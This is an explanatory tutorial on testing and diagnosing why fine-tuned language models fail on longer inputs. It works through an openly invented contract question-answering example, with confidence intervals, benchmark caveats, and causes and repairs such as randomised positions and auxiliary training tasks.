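A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 20 steps 98% of the time, 200 steps 82% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. A score of 82% at 200 steps would therefore be no evidence of a special problem with length. A score of 30% would be evidence of one, because the error rate per step would have risen from 0.1% to 0.6% (0.994^200 ≈ 0.30).

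The team can test whether the error rate is constant by estimating p from problems of the trained lengths, predicting the score on longer ones and comparing the prediction with the result. The prediction is less precise than it looks. If the model solves 196 of 200 problems with 20 steps, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 95.0% to 99.2%. Raising those figures to the tenth power gives a predicted success rate of 60% to 92% at 200 steps. A measured score of 30% is clearly too low for a constant error rate, but 65% would be compatible with one. Scoring the individual steps gives a better estimate, because 200 problems with 20 steps each provide 4,000 steps.

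Measurements suggest that the error rate per step often rises as a task goes on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a whole number attached to each. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, was still free of errors in fewer than half of its tasks. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have been free of errors in 86% of them.

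Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each turn given the total the model had reached so far, so an early mistake did not make all the later turns wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. When all of these were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. When some were wrong, accuracy fell further. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own.

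Very large models barely declined by turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the effect depends a lot on the kind of model. GPT-5, released in 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, its accuracy per step would be about 99.99%.

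The independence assumption can also make long answers look less accurate than they are. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors concentrate at a few important decisions, while most tokens are unlikely to be wrong. If a 2,000-token answer contains only 50 such decisions, each with 99.9% accuracy, the whole answer is right 95% of the time, compared with 14% if all 2,000 tokens had that error rate. The exponent should therefore be the number of important decisions, which is often hard to count.

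*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) also challenges the pessimistic view. It describes a model computing an MD5 checksum through 196 dependent tool calls, with repeated attempts at individual operations to make the arithmetic reliable. But at 99.9% accuracy per step, a 196-step chain would succeed 82% of the time. Success at that length shows that errors were rare, and is compatible with errors accumulating.

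A model could follow the right procedure throughout and still make more errors per step on longer problems. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), small internal errors produce a wrong token only when they pass a threshold, and the variance of the largest error grows with length. A higher error rate per step therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a rule that works only at the trained lengths.

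Accumulated errors are not a convincing explanation of a low score on a test of the team's main claim, because the question depends on one clause and the answer has about 40 tokens, however long the contract is. These errors matter if users request long summaries or ask questions that require following many cross-references.

### How many questions are enough

If the model answers 190 of 200 questions correctly, its accuracy on the test is 95%, but another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how large such differences could be. For right-or-wrong scores, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

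$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the measured accuracy, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For 190 correct answers out of 200, the interval runs from 91% to 97%, which narrowly supports a claim of at least 90% accuracy. A result of 185 out of 200 would not support that claim, because its interval runs from 88% to 95%.

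The simpler textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works poorly when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. In *LatentMD*'s (2026) example of a perfect score on 180 items, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if no error were possible, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several kinds of interval on small tests and recommends Wilson's for right-or-wrong scores.

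The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so 200 questions about 20 contracts give less information than 200 questions about 200 contracts. In the worst case, the model gets every question about a contract right or every one wrong. The team would then have only 20 independent observations, and 19 correct out of 20 gives an interval from 76% to 99%. Long contracts are expensive to collect and annotate, but asking one question about each of many contracts is better than asking many questions about each of a few.

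The interval also covers only the uncertainty in one checkpoint's accuracy on contracts like those in the test. To claim that its training method produces good models, the team also has to show how much the results vary between seeds.

### What RULER and HELMET can add

A team with few long contracts may want to use a public benchmark. RULER is convenient because a program generates its examples, 500 per task at each length in the standard setup, but it is slow to run on very long texts. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) reports that a full RULER evaluation of an 8-billion-parameter model, at lengths up to a million tokens, took about four days even with only 100 examples per task at 256K tokens and beyond.

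Neither benchmark can show that a model answers questions about contracts. Across 35 models at 128K tokens, Yen and colleagues found that the rank correlation between RULER's average score and scores on each kind of realistic task was below 0.85. A single model's results can also differ greatly between tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.2 on HELMET's recall tasks at that length, but 2.9 on writing answers with citations. HELMET's retrieval-augmented question-answering tasks predicted results on other realistic tasks better than simple synthetic tasks did, and they also most resemble finding one clause in a long contract.

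Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that RULER does not report results by the position of the key information, that they did little testing with different prompts, and that they could not check how well its artificial tasks represent real ones. They recommend it as a convenient check but say more realistic tests should take priority. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) adds that RULER does not separate the effect of harder tasks from that of longer texts. *LongPO* (2025) leaves out the tasks that involve finding frequent words, because models struggle to count words as well as to handle long texts.

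The test setup can also change the scores a lot. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that scored about zero on RULER's question-answering tasks, while its scores on the other tasks looked normal. The report traces the problem to the prompt format, which led the model to write more questions of the same kind instead of answering. *RecaLLM* (2026) warns that prompts that require an immediate answer can put reasoning models at a disadvantage. *WavePrune* (2026) found that HELMET's limit on answer length cut off answers in two recall tasks, which made the results extremely unstable.

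These problems matter especially for a fine-tuned model, which may have learned to answer everything in the style of its training examples. A low RULER score could then reflect that style rather than difficulty with length.

A model scored at a given length may not have read a text of that length. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a RULER evaluation that cut each text down to fit the model's window. A model could still answer correctly if the planted fact remained in the shortened text.

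HELMET shortens documents for long-document question answering and summarisation by removing text from the end, so the answer is more likely to be missing at 8K tokens than at 128K. This probably helps explain why GPT-4o's score on long-document questions rose from 41.8 at 8K tokens to 59.3 at 128K. The rise does not show that the model reads long documents better than short ones.

Bertsch and colleagues found that RULER and HELMET agreed closely across their 26 OlmPool models, which is some evidence in the benchmarks' favour. The agreement may be closer than usual because the models shared their training data and the comparison left out tasks with long written answers.

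Either benchmark would be most useful here if the team ran it before and after fine-tuning, with identical prompts and settings. A large fall in scores at 32K tokens but not at 4K would suggest that fine-tuning had damaged the model's general ability to use long texts. Stable scores would suggest that this ability was intact, but the team would still need to test the model on contracts.

### An invented test report

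The following report is invented, but it shows what the team should record.

The team fine-tuned a model on contracts of up to 2,000 tokens with five different seeds. It chose one run and one checkpoint by accuracy on a development set of long contracts. The final test set has 200 questions at each length, each about a different contract. An answer counts as correct if it finishes with an end token and matches the reference after the team standardises numbers and punctuation. Without the contract, the model answers 20% of the questions correctly.

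| Contract length (tokens) | Correct, of 200 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Chance-adjusted | Padded short contracts | Range over five seeds, development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 193 | 96.5% | 93–98% | 0.96 | (no padding) | 96–97% |
| 3,000 | 191 | 95.5% | 92–98% | 0.94 | 96% | 94–96% |
| 4,000 | 190 | 95.0% | 91–97% | 0.94 | 96% | 89–95% |
| 8,000 | 171 | 85.5% | 80–90% | 0.82 | 91% | 60–88% |
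| 15,000–25,000 | 104 | 52.0% | 45–59% | 0.40 | 66% | 19–57% |

The column for padded contracts uses the same 200 questions as the first row, with irrelevant clauses added to the contracts to reach each length (20,000 tokens in the last row). Because the questions stay the same, the drop in accuracy from 96.5% to 66% comes from the added text alone. Accuracy on the real contracts in the last row is even lower, perhaps because their questions are harder.

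The report supports this claim: "On contracts of up to 4,000 tokens, of the kinds included in the test, this checkpoint gives exactly correct answers to at least 90% of questions that a single clause can answer." It contradicts the claim the team hoped to make about contracts of 15,000 to 25,000 tokens, because the upper end of the interval for accuracy at those lengths is only 59%. The supported claim applies only to this checkpoint, because results vary enough between seeds that another run with the same data and settings might not reach 90% at 4,000 tokens.

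Suppose the team had stopped testing at 4,000 tokens, twice the trained length. Accuracy there was still 95%, only 1.5 points lower than at 1,800 tokens. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have been about 84% at 20,000 tokens, but the table shows 52%. The first three rows give no sign of this sharper fall. As with the two parity rules, results up to one length cannot show what happens beyond it.

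Kuo and colleagues' results include a similar case. Their best method for listing distinct symbols, trained on lengths below 20, averaged at least 90% at length 40 but below 90% at every tested length from 45 to 60, even with the oracle's choice of K.

A model with no special weakness on long contracts could still fail at ten times the trained length if longer contracts require more steps. If it is 95% accurate at 4,000 tokens and its error rate per step is constant, its accuracy at 20,000 tokens would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

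## Finding why a model fails on longer sequences

The contract model in the invented report answered 52% of questions correctly at around 20,000 tokens. Accumulated errors alone would not explain a score that low, so the model probably has a problem specific to long contracts. Research points to four common causes: distances that the model never had to use in training, a learned answer length, a rule that works only at the trained lengths, and attention spread over too many tokens. Any of these can occur even when training loss is low. They need different fixes, so the team should find out which one applies before training the model again.

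### Distances that training never used

If neither pretraining nor fine-tuning covered the rotary angles between tokens 20,000 positions apart, the attention scores at such distances can be meaningless and the output may become incoherent. This probably happened to the Llama-2 model that failed on long strings of arithmetic. Position interpolation is one way to avoid such angles. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that recurrent models can fail in a similar way when they enter internal states that never occurred in training.

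A model can also fail at a distance whose angles were all covered in training, if no training example required it to retrieve anything from that far back. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, isolated this problem by keeping every sequence at 256 tokens. They trained small transformers from scratch to remember ten random numbers and reproduce them after a delay, which was 15 to 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in testing. The models had computed attention across all these distances during training, but had never needed a number from 100 tokens back.

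All the models were accurate at the delays they were trained on. At other delays, models with rotary encoding did worst. Models with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as distance grows, did better, and models with no position encoding, which can still infer order because each token attends only to earlier ones, did best. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the improvement was smaller than the increase in range. These results come from the best of five runs on an artificial task, and Nevermann and Gros did not test pretrained models, so the results do not justify removing rotary encoding from a pretrained model.

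They do suggest that the contract team should check how far back the relevant text is in its examples, as well as how long the examples are. If most answers depend on the last few hundred tokens of a 2,000-token contract, the model has seen few training examples that use a clause 1,500 tokens back. When distance is the problem, the model will probably give a fluent answer with content from the wrong place, such as the payment period instead of the notice period.

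To check whether distance is the cause, the team can move the relevant clause to just before the question and leave the rest of the 20,000-token contract unchanged. If accuracy recovers, distance was probably the cause, because the number of tokens is the same. The team could also take a 1,800-token contract and number the question's tokens as if 18,000 others came before them. A correct answer suggests that the model can handle the distance, but a wrong one is harder to interpret because long gaps in the numbering may cause problems of their own.

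One tested repair is to randomise positions during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues proposed this method in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), and Zhou, Alon and colleagues used it in the addition experiments. If a 2,000-token contract received increasing positions drawn at random from 1 to 25,000, its first and last tokens would be almost 25,000 positions apart, and the slowest rotary pair in the earlier example would turn about 165 degrees between them instead of 13. The tokens stay in order, but the model can no longer rely on exact distances.

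Ruoss and colleagues trained small transformers on 15 artificial tasks with sequences of up to 40 tokens, then tested them on sequences of 41 to 500 tokens. With rotary encoding, randomised positions raised accuracy from 31% to almost 100% on a sorting task (guessing gives 20%) and from 52% to 70% on reversing a string (guessing gives 50%). On parity, accuracy stayed near 50%, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the only obstacle in that task. Each score comes from the best of 30 runs.

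Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, applied the idea to larger pretrained models and combined it with YaRN. YaRN rescales attention scores and slows the rotary pairs, mainly those that already turn slowly. The researchers drew positions from a range that grew with each pass through the data. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples of up to 8K tokens. Each question required combining three facts from a long passage.

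| Fine-tuning method | Up to 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 95.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 90.2 | 63.0 |
| LoRA with YaRN | 90.5 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 67.2 |
| LoRA with YaRN and randomised positions | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 83.9 |

The gain is large at 128K tokens, but at 64K there is no gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning did well at 64K, eight times its training length, perhaps because the original model already accepted 32K tokens.

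For a test of retrieval from long conversations, the model was trained on only 60 examples of 4K to 8K tokens. Randomised positions raised its score at 64K to 128K from 31.7 to 68.8, but lowered it at 8K to 16K from 96.6 to 69.2, so a team whose inputs are mostly about twice the training length would have done better without them. On multiple-choice questions about real documents, randomised positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only about 1.5 points over YaRN alone. The percentages fit a test of roughly 65 questions per length range, so the gain would be one question in each range.

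Researchers are still developing the method. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw fractional positions instead of whole numbers and also report better performance on longer inputs.

### A learned answer length

Suppose a contract gives the supplier 30 duties, but no training answer listed more than eight. The model may list the first eight correctly and then stop.

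Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, found an extreme case of failure on longer sequences in transformers trained to edit strings of 11 to 15 characters, for example by copying them or adding a character. On new strings of those lengths, accuracy was 84% for reversing a string and 100% for the other five tasks. On strings of 16 to 20 characters, it was 0% for all six.

They also trained English–Czech translation models, each on translations whose lengths fell within a single ten-token range. Models trained on short translations produced short ones even when the source sentence was long. A model trained on translations of 71 to 80 tokens produced output up to ten times too long when the correct translation had at most ten tokens.

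Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, looked more closely at the wrong answers. They trained one-layer transformers on strings of a's and b's, which were 31 to 40 letters long in one set of runs. When the models had to copy longer strings, almost no answer matched exactly, but most were correct up to the point where they stopped. The same happened when the models had to swap every a for b and every b for a.

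In another version, the experimenters padded every training answer to 70 tokens with other symbols, so that the end token was always in the same position. On longer strings, the models still stopped copying too early and began the padding. So they had learned a typical length for the copied part as well as a position for the end token.

Exact match gives a correct but unfinished answer the same score as nonsense. To tell them apart, the team can set the end token's probability to zero until the answer is as long as the reference answer, then score the additional text. If the model lists duties 9 to 30 correctly, the problem was the answer length it had learned. If it repeats itself or invents duties, it has problems besides stopping early. Zavoral and colleagues suggested this check but did not run it. Blocking the end token probably would not have helped their models reverse strings, because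 their answers to longer inputs were wrong from the beginning.

Blocking the end token is less useful as a repair, because in ordinary use nobody knows how long the answer should be.

There is some evidence of the same problem in larger models. In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to carry out short programs step by step. On inputs longer than those in training, a large share of the errors came from repeating a loop the wrong number of times. Some models left the loop too early, while others kept going until they ran out of space. The researchers did not force the models that stopped early to continue, so we don't know whether they could have finished correctly. The answers from Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models shrank to a fraction of their former length, which is another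 sign that large models pick up a typical answer length.

An easy fix is to join short examples. Variš and Bojar combined short sentence pairs into training examples whose translations had 51 to 60 tokens. Models trained on examples joined from translations of 11 to 20 or 21 to 30 tokens did about as well on long sentences as a model trained on genuinely long ones. A model trained on examples joined from translations of at most ten tokens did worse once the test translations exceeded 40 tokens, probably because its examples never linked words more than about ten tokens apart. Joining can therefore teach a model to write more, but it doesn't teach it to use distant text, for the same reason that packing doesn't. Joined examples also contain later positions, so some of the benefit may have come from training on those positions.

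The contract team could join several questions about one contract into a single example with one long answer. This might help with long lists and summaries, but it would not help with the team's main claim, which is about short answers.

### A rule that works only at the trained lengths

A model can write an answer of the right length, attend to the right places and still apply a rule that fails on longer problems. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules with a generalised version of parity. The model reads a list of numbers from 0 to m − 1 and has to give their sum modulo m, the remainder after dividing the sum by m. With m = 5, the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 sums to 10, so the answer is 0. Parity is the case m = 2.

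A model could solve this at any length by keeping a running total. The researchers trained some models on the final answer alone and others on every running total, written either after the whole list or beside each number. They compared a six-layer transformer with recurrent models for values of m up to 100 and maximum lengths from 5 to 30. For each combination, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. They report more than 200,000 training runs.

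They then gave the models the largest available training sets, up to 16 million examples, and tested them at twice the maximum trained length. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformers scored within a few hundredths of 0 in every setting. Many had never learned the task at the trained lengths, so their scores can't be used to tell whether the added length caused the failure. But with m = 5, trained lengths up to 20 and running totals after the list, a transformer needed only about 1,700 examples to learn the task, but still scored no better than chance at length 40. Recurrent models that output a running total beside each number were nearly always perfect at twice the trained length.

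Unfamiliar positions could also explain the transformers' failure. Their design followed GPT-2, which normally learns a separate vector for each position, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training sequence.

The paper's other measurement avoids this problem because it uses only trained lengths. If a model learns one rule for all lengths, examples of one length should help it with the others. The researchers measured this with a sharing factor:

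$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L}N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

Here N_n is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L together. If separate models for four lengths need 100 examples each and one model for all four needs 100 in total, κ is 4. A value near 1 suggests that the model learns each length separately, and a value below 1 suggests that learning some lengths interferes with learning others.

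For transformers, κ was about 1 or lower with every answer format. When the running totals came after the list, κ was 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined. For recurrent models, κ was far above 1 when they were trained on final answers or on running totals beside each number, and these were also the formats in which they could generalise to longer lists.

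This is good evidence that the transformers shared little between lengths, but it doesn't show what rules they had learned. One contributing factor may be that the mixed task requires a more flexible way of finding the number needed for each new total. When the running totals follow the list, that number is roughly one list length back, so its distance is constant only if all lists have the same length. The experiment also used small models trained from scratch, which lack whatever a pretrained model has already learned about repeated steps.

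To check the contract model for a length-bound rule, the team should add steps without adding length. Suppose no training contract had more than two amendments to the same clause. The team could write 1,800-token contracts with four very short amendments to the notice clause and ask for the current notice period. If the model gives the period from the second amendment, it may have learned to apply two amendments and ignore the rest. The text length, the distances and the answer length are within the trained ranges, so they can't explain the mistake. The team could then change only the fourth amendment, since a model that ignores it will give the same answer as before. The team should also check the individual steps, because ordinary errors can accumulate even when the rule is right.

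### Attention spread over more tokens

Attention turns scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one token in a text of n tokens contains the notice period and has a score of s, while every other token has a score of 0. The weight on the relevant token is

$$w=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n-1}$$

The advantage s is fixed, but the denominator grows with every added token. For s = 8, this gives the following weights.

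| Tokens in the text | Weight on the relevant token | Advantage needed to keep the weight at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60% | 8.0 |
| 20,000 | 13% | 10.3 |
| 200,000 | 1.5% | 12.6 |

The advantage must grow by 2.3 points, the natural logarithm of 10, for each tenfold increase in length. Training on 2,000-token contracts does not teach the model to produce a larger advantage than contracts of that length require.

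*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves a general version of this. Entropy measures how evenly the attention weights are spread, and its maximum for n tokens is log n. If the scores stay within fixed limits, the ratio of the entropy to this maximum tends to 1 as the text grows. The theorem does not give a length at which a model fails. In the example, the relevant token still has almost 3,000 times the weight of any other token at 20,000 tokens. If the other tokens' contributions largely cancel out, later layers may still be able to use the relevant token's.

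This may be why *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) found that normalising the output of attention can reduce the harm on several algorithmic tasks. Normalising rescales the output, which makes a weak but clean signal strong again.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes language models' failures on a retrieval task to this spreading as the number of documents grows. It studies two kinds of repair. One changes the softmax, for example by adding a learned constant to the denominator, so that an attention head with no strong match contributes little instead of an average of irrelevant tokens. The other scores whole documents first and then restricts attention to a shortlist.

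A shortlist can also consist of individual tokens. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that if a model attends to only the k highest-scoring tokens, the entropy of its attention cannot exceed log k, however long the text is. In the example above, keeping 500 tokens would give the relevant one a weight of 86% at any length, if it made the shortlist. The same paper shows that attention can spread out again when a method averages the weights from several attention heads before choosing the shortlist.

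A related approach multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with length. Multiplying by ln 20,000 / ln 2,000, or about 1.3, would raise the advantage from 8 to 10.4 and the weight at 20,000 tokens from 13% to 63%. Real scores vary more than in this example, and irrelevant tokens with fairly high scores would also gain weight relative to the rest.

Spread attention and an unfamiliar distance can cause similar errors, in which the model may miss the clause or confuse it with another. Moving the clause next to the question helps tell the two causes apart. If accuracy stays low, the number of tokens is a more likely cause than distance. A team with access to the model's internal values can also compare attention scores before softmax. In the heads that normally find the clause, spreading leaves the clause's score about the same but lowers its attention weight, while an unfamiliar distance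 would lower the score itself.

### Combining the checks

The invented results below continue the contract example. Every row uses the 200 questions from the earlier test with padded contracts, except the last, which needs new questions about amended clauses.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original contracts, 1,800 tokens | 96.5% |
| Padded to 20,000 tokens | 66% |
| Padded, with the relevant clause next to the question | 91% |
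| Padded, with the end token blocked | 66% |
| 1,800 tokens, with four amendments to one clause | 95% |

Moving the clause next to the question recovers 25 of the 30.5 points lost to padding, so distance is probably the main cause. The remaining 5.5 points may come from spread attention. Blocking the end token changes nothing, as expected with short answers, and the model handles extra amendments. The team should therefore first try randomised positions or training examples that depend on more distant clauses. If accuracy had stayed near 66% after the clause was moved, a shortlist of relevant sections would have been a better first choice.

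### Repairs that work through the training data

If the model has learned the wrong rule, changing the position encoding is unlikely to be enough. The most direct fix is to train on longer examples of the task, and even a modest number may help. When longer examples are scarce, two other kinds of training data have sometimes helped.

Hu and colleagues taught models to follow written rules. Each prompt contained a short program for solving the problem, and the model had to repeat each line before carrying it out and write down the variables before and after. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 models on 76 tasks with problems of length 1 to 15, measured in units such as digits or list items. They then fine-tuned the models on each of 12 new tasks, using 5,000 examples of lengths 1 to 5, and tested them on lengths 6 to 30.

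The 32-billion-parameter model lost very little accuracy even at length 30, while the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy declined slowly. Models that skipped the first stage, including those trained with the same written rules, declined faster on many tasks. On most tasks, training losses ended at similar levels with and without the first stage. Early checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter models that had been through the first stage had higher training losses than the finished models that had skipped it, but they performed better on longer problems.

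*Beyond Single-Task* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that covers 86 tasks. After fine-tuning on additions of one to five digits, the 32-billion-parameter model got 95% of 30-digit additions right, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 32% for QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from the same period.

The jump from 5 to 30 is less dramatic than it looks, because the first stage already included other tasks with lengths up to 15. The researchers also used problems of length 31 to decide when to stop that stage, so their procedure did not rely only on short examples. The method requires a rule that someone can write down and steps that are each easy. A team could write such a rule for applying amendments in date order, but probably not for interpreting an ambiguous clause.

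In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on both the original task and a related task with longer examples. In one experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits and subtract numbers of up to 32 digits. Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, but the best of those that also learned subtraction could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Pairing related tasks in this way also worked for string editing and finding paths through mazes.

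The related task improved accuracy on longer additions only if it shared some of the procedure for addition. When the longer task had the format of addition but only required copying the first number, accuracy did not improve, so exposure to longer inputs was not enough. The gain also varied greatly between seeds and from one checkpoint to the next, and accuracy remained low beyond the length of the related task.

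The approach also worked when Cai and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained language model. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned different pretraining checkpoints of the same model without a longer related task, and later checkpoints generalised better to longer additions and mazes. This supports the idea that pretraining on ordinary text supplies part of what a model needs to generalise to longer sequences.

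*Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks* (Awasthi et al., 2025) also reports that training on additional tasks led to large improvements, including on sorting and reversing sequences.

A suitable related task for the contract team might be quoting the clause with a given number. Software could generate such examples from long contracts without a lawyer's help. However, in Cai and colleagues' addition experiments, the benefit was strongest when one task's maximum length was at most twice the other's, and going from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens is a tenfold increase. The team might also have to lengthen its contract questions in stages. Nobody has shown that the approach works for tasks like these.

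### Testing the repaired model

The team needs to test a repair on new long contracts, because it chose the repair by studying failures on the old ones. It should also train a comparison model for the same number of steps without the repair, since additional training alone can change the results. It needs to repeat both training runs with several random seeds.

The test should again include the trained lengths and those just beyond them, because randomised positions lowered some of Qwen2.5-7B's scores at those lengths, and dropout lowered SmolLM3's at the trained length.

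Small drops in accuracy are easier to detect if both models answer the same questions. Suppose the repaired model gets 187 of 200 short-contract questions right and the comparison model gets 193, with nine questions that only the comparison model gets right and three that only the repaired model gets right. If the models were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the team would need more questions to know whether the repair had made the model worse on short contracts.

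Some repairs also change what the team can claim. If the team added contracts of up to 20,000 tokens to the training data, a good score at 20,000 tokens is an in-distribution result. It may be just as useful, but it is no longer evidence of length generalisation. The team could then claim that the model, trained on contracts of up to 20,000 tokens, answers at least 90% of single-clause questions correctly up to that length. A claim about 40,000-token contracts would need a separate test.

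If the team used randomised positions, it should state their range, even if the model trained only on texts of up to 2,000 tokens. If that range ended at 25,000, good results at 20,000 tokens give little reason to expect success at 40,000. If the team used a longer related task, it should report the maximum training length for both that task and the contract questions.
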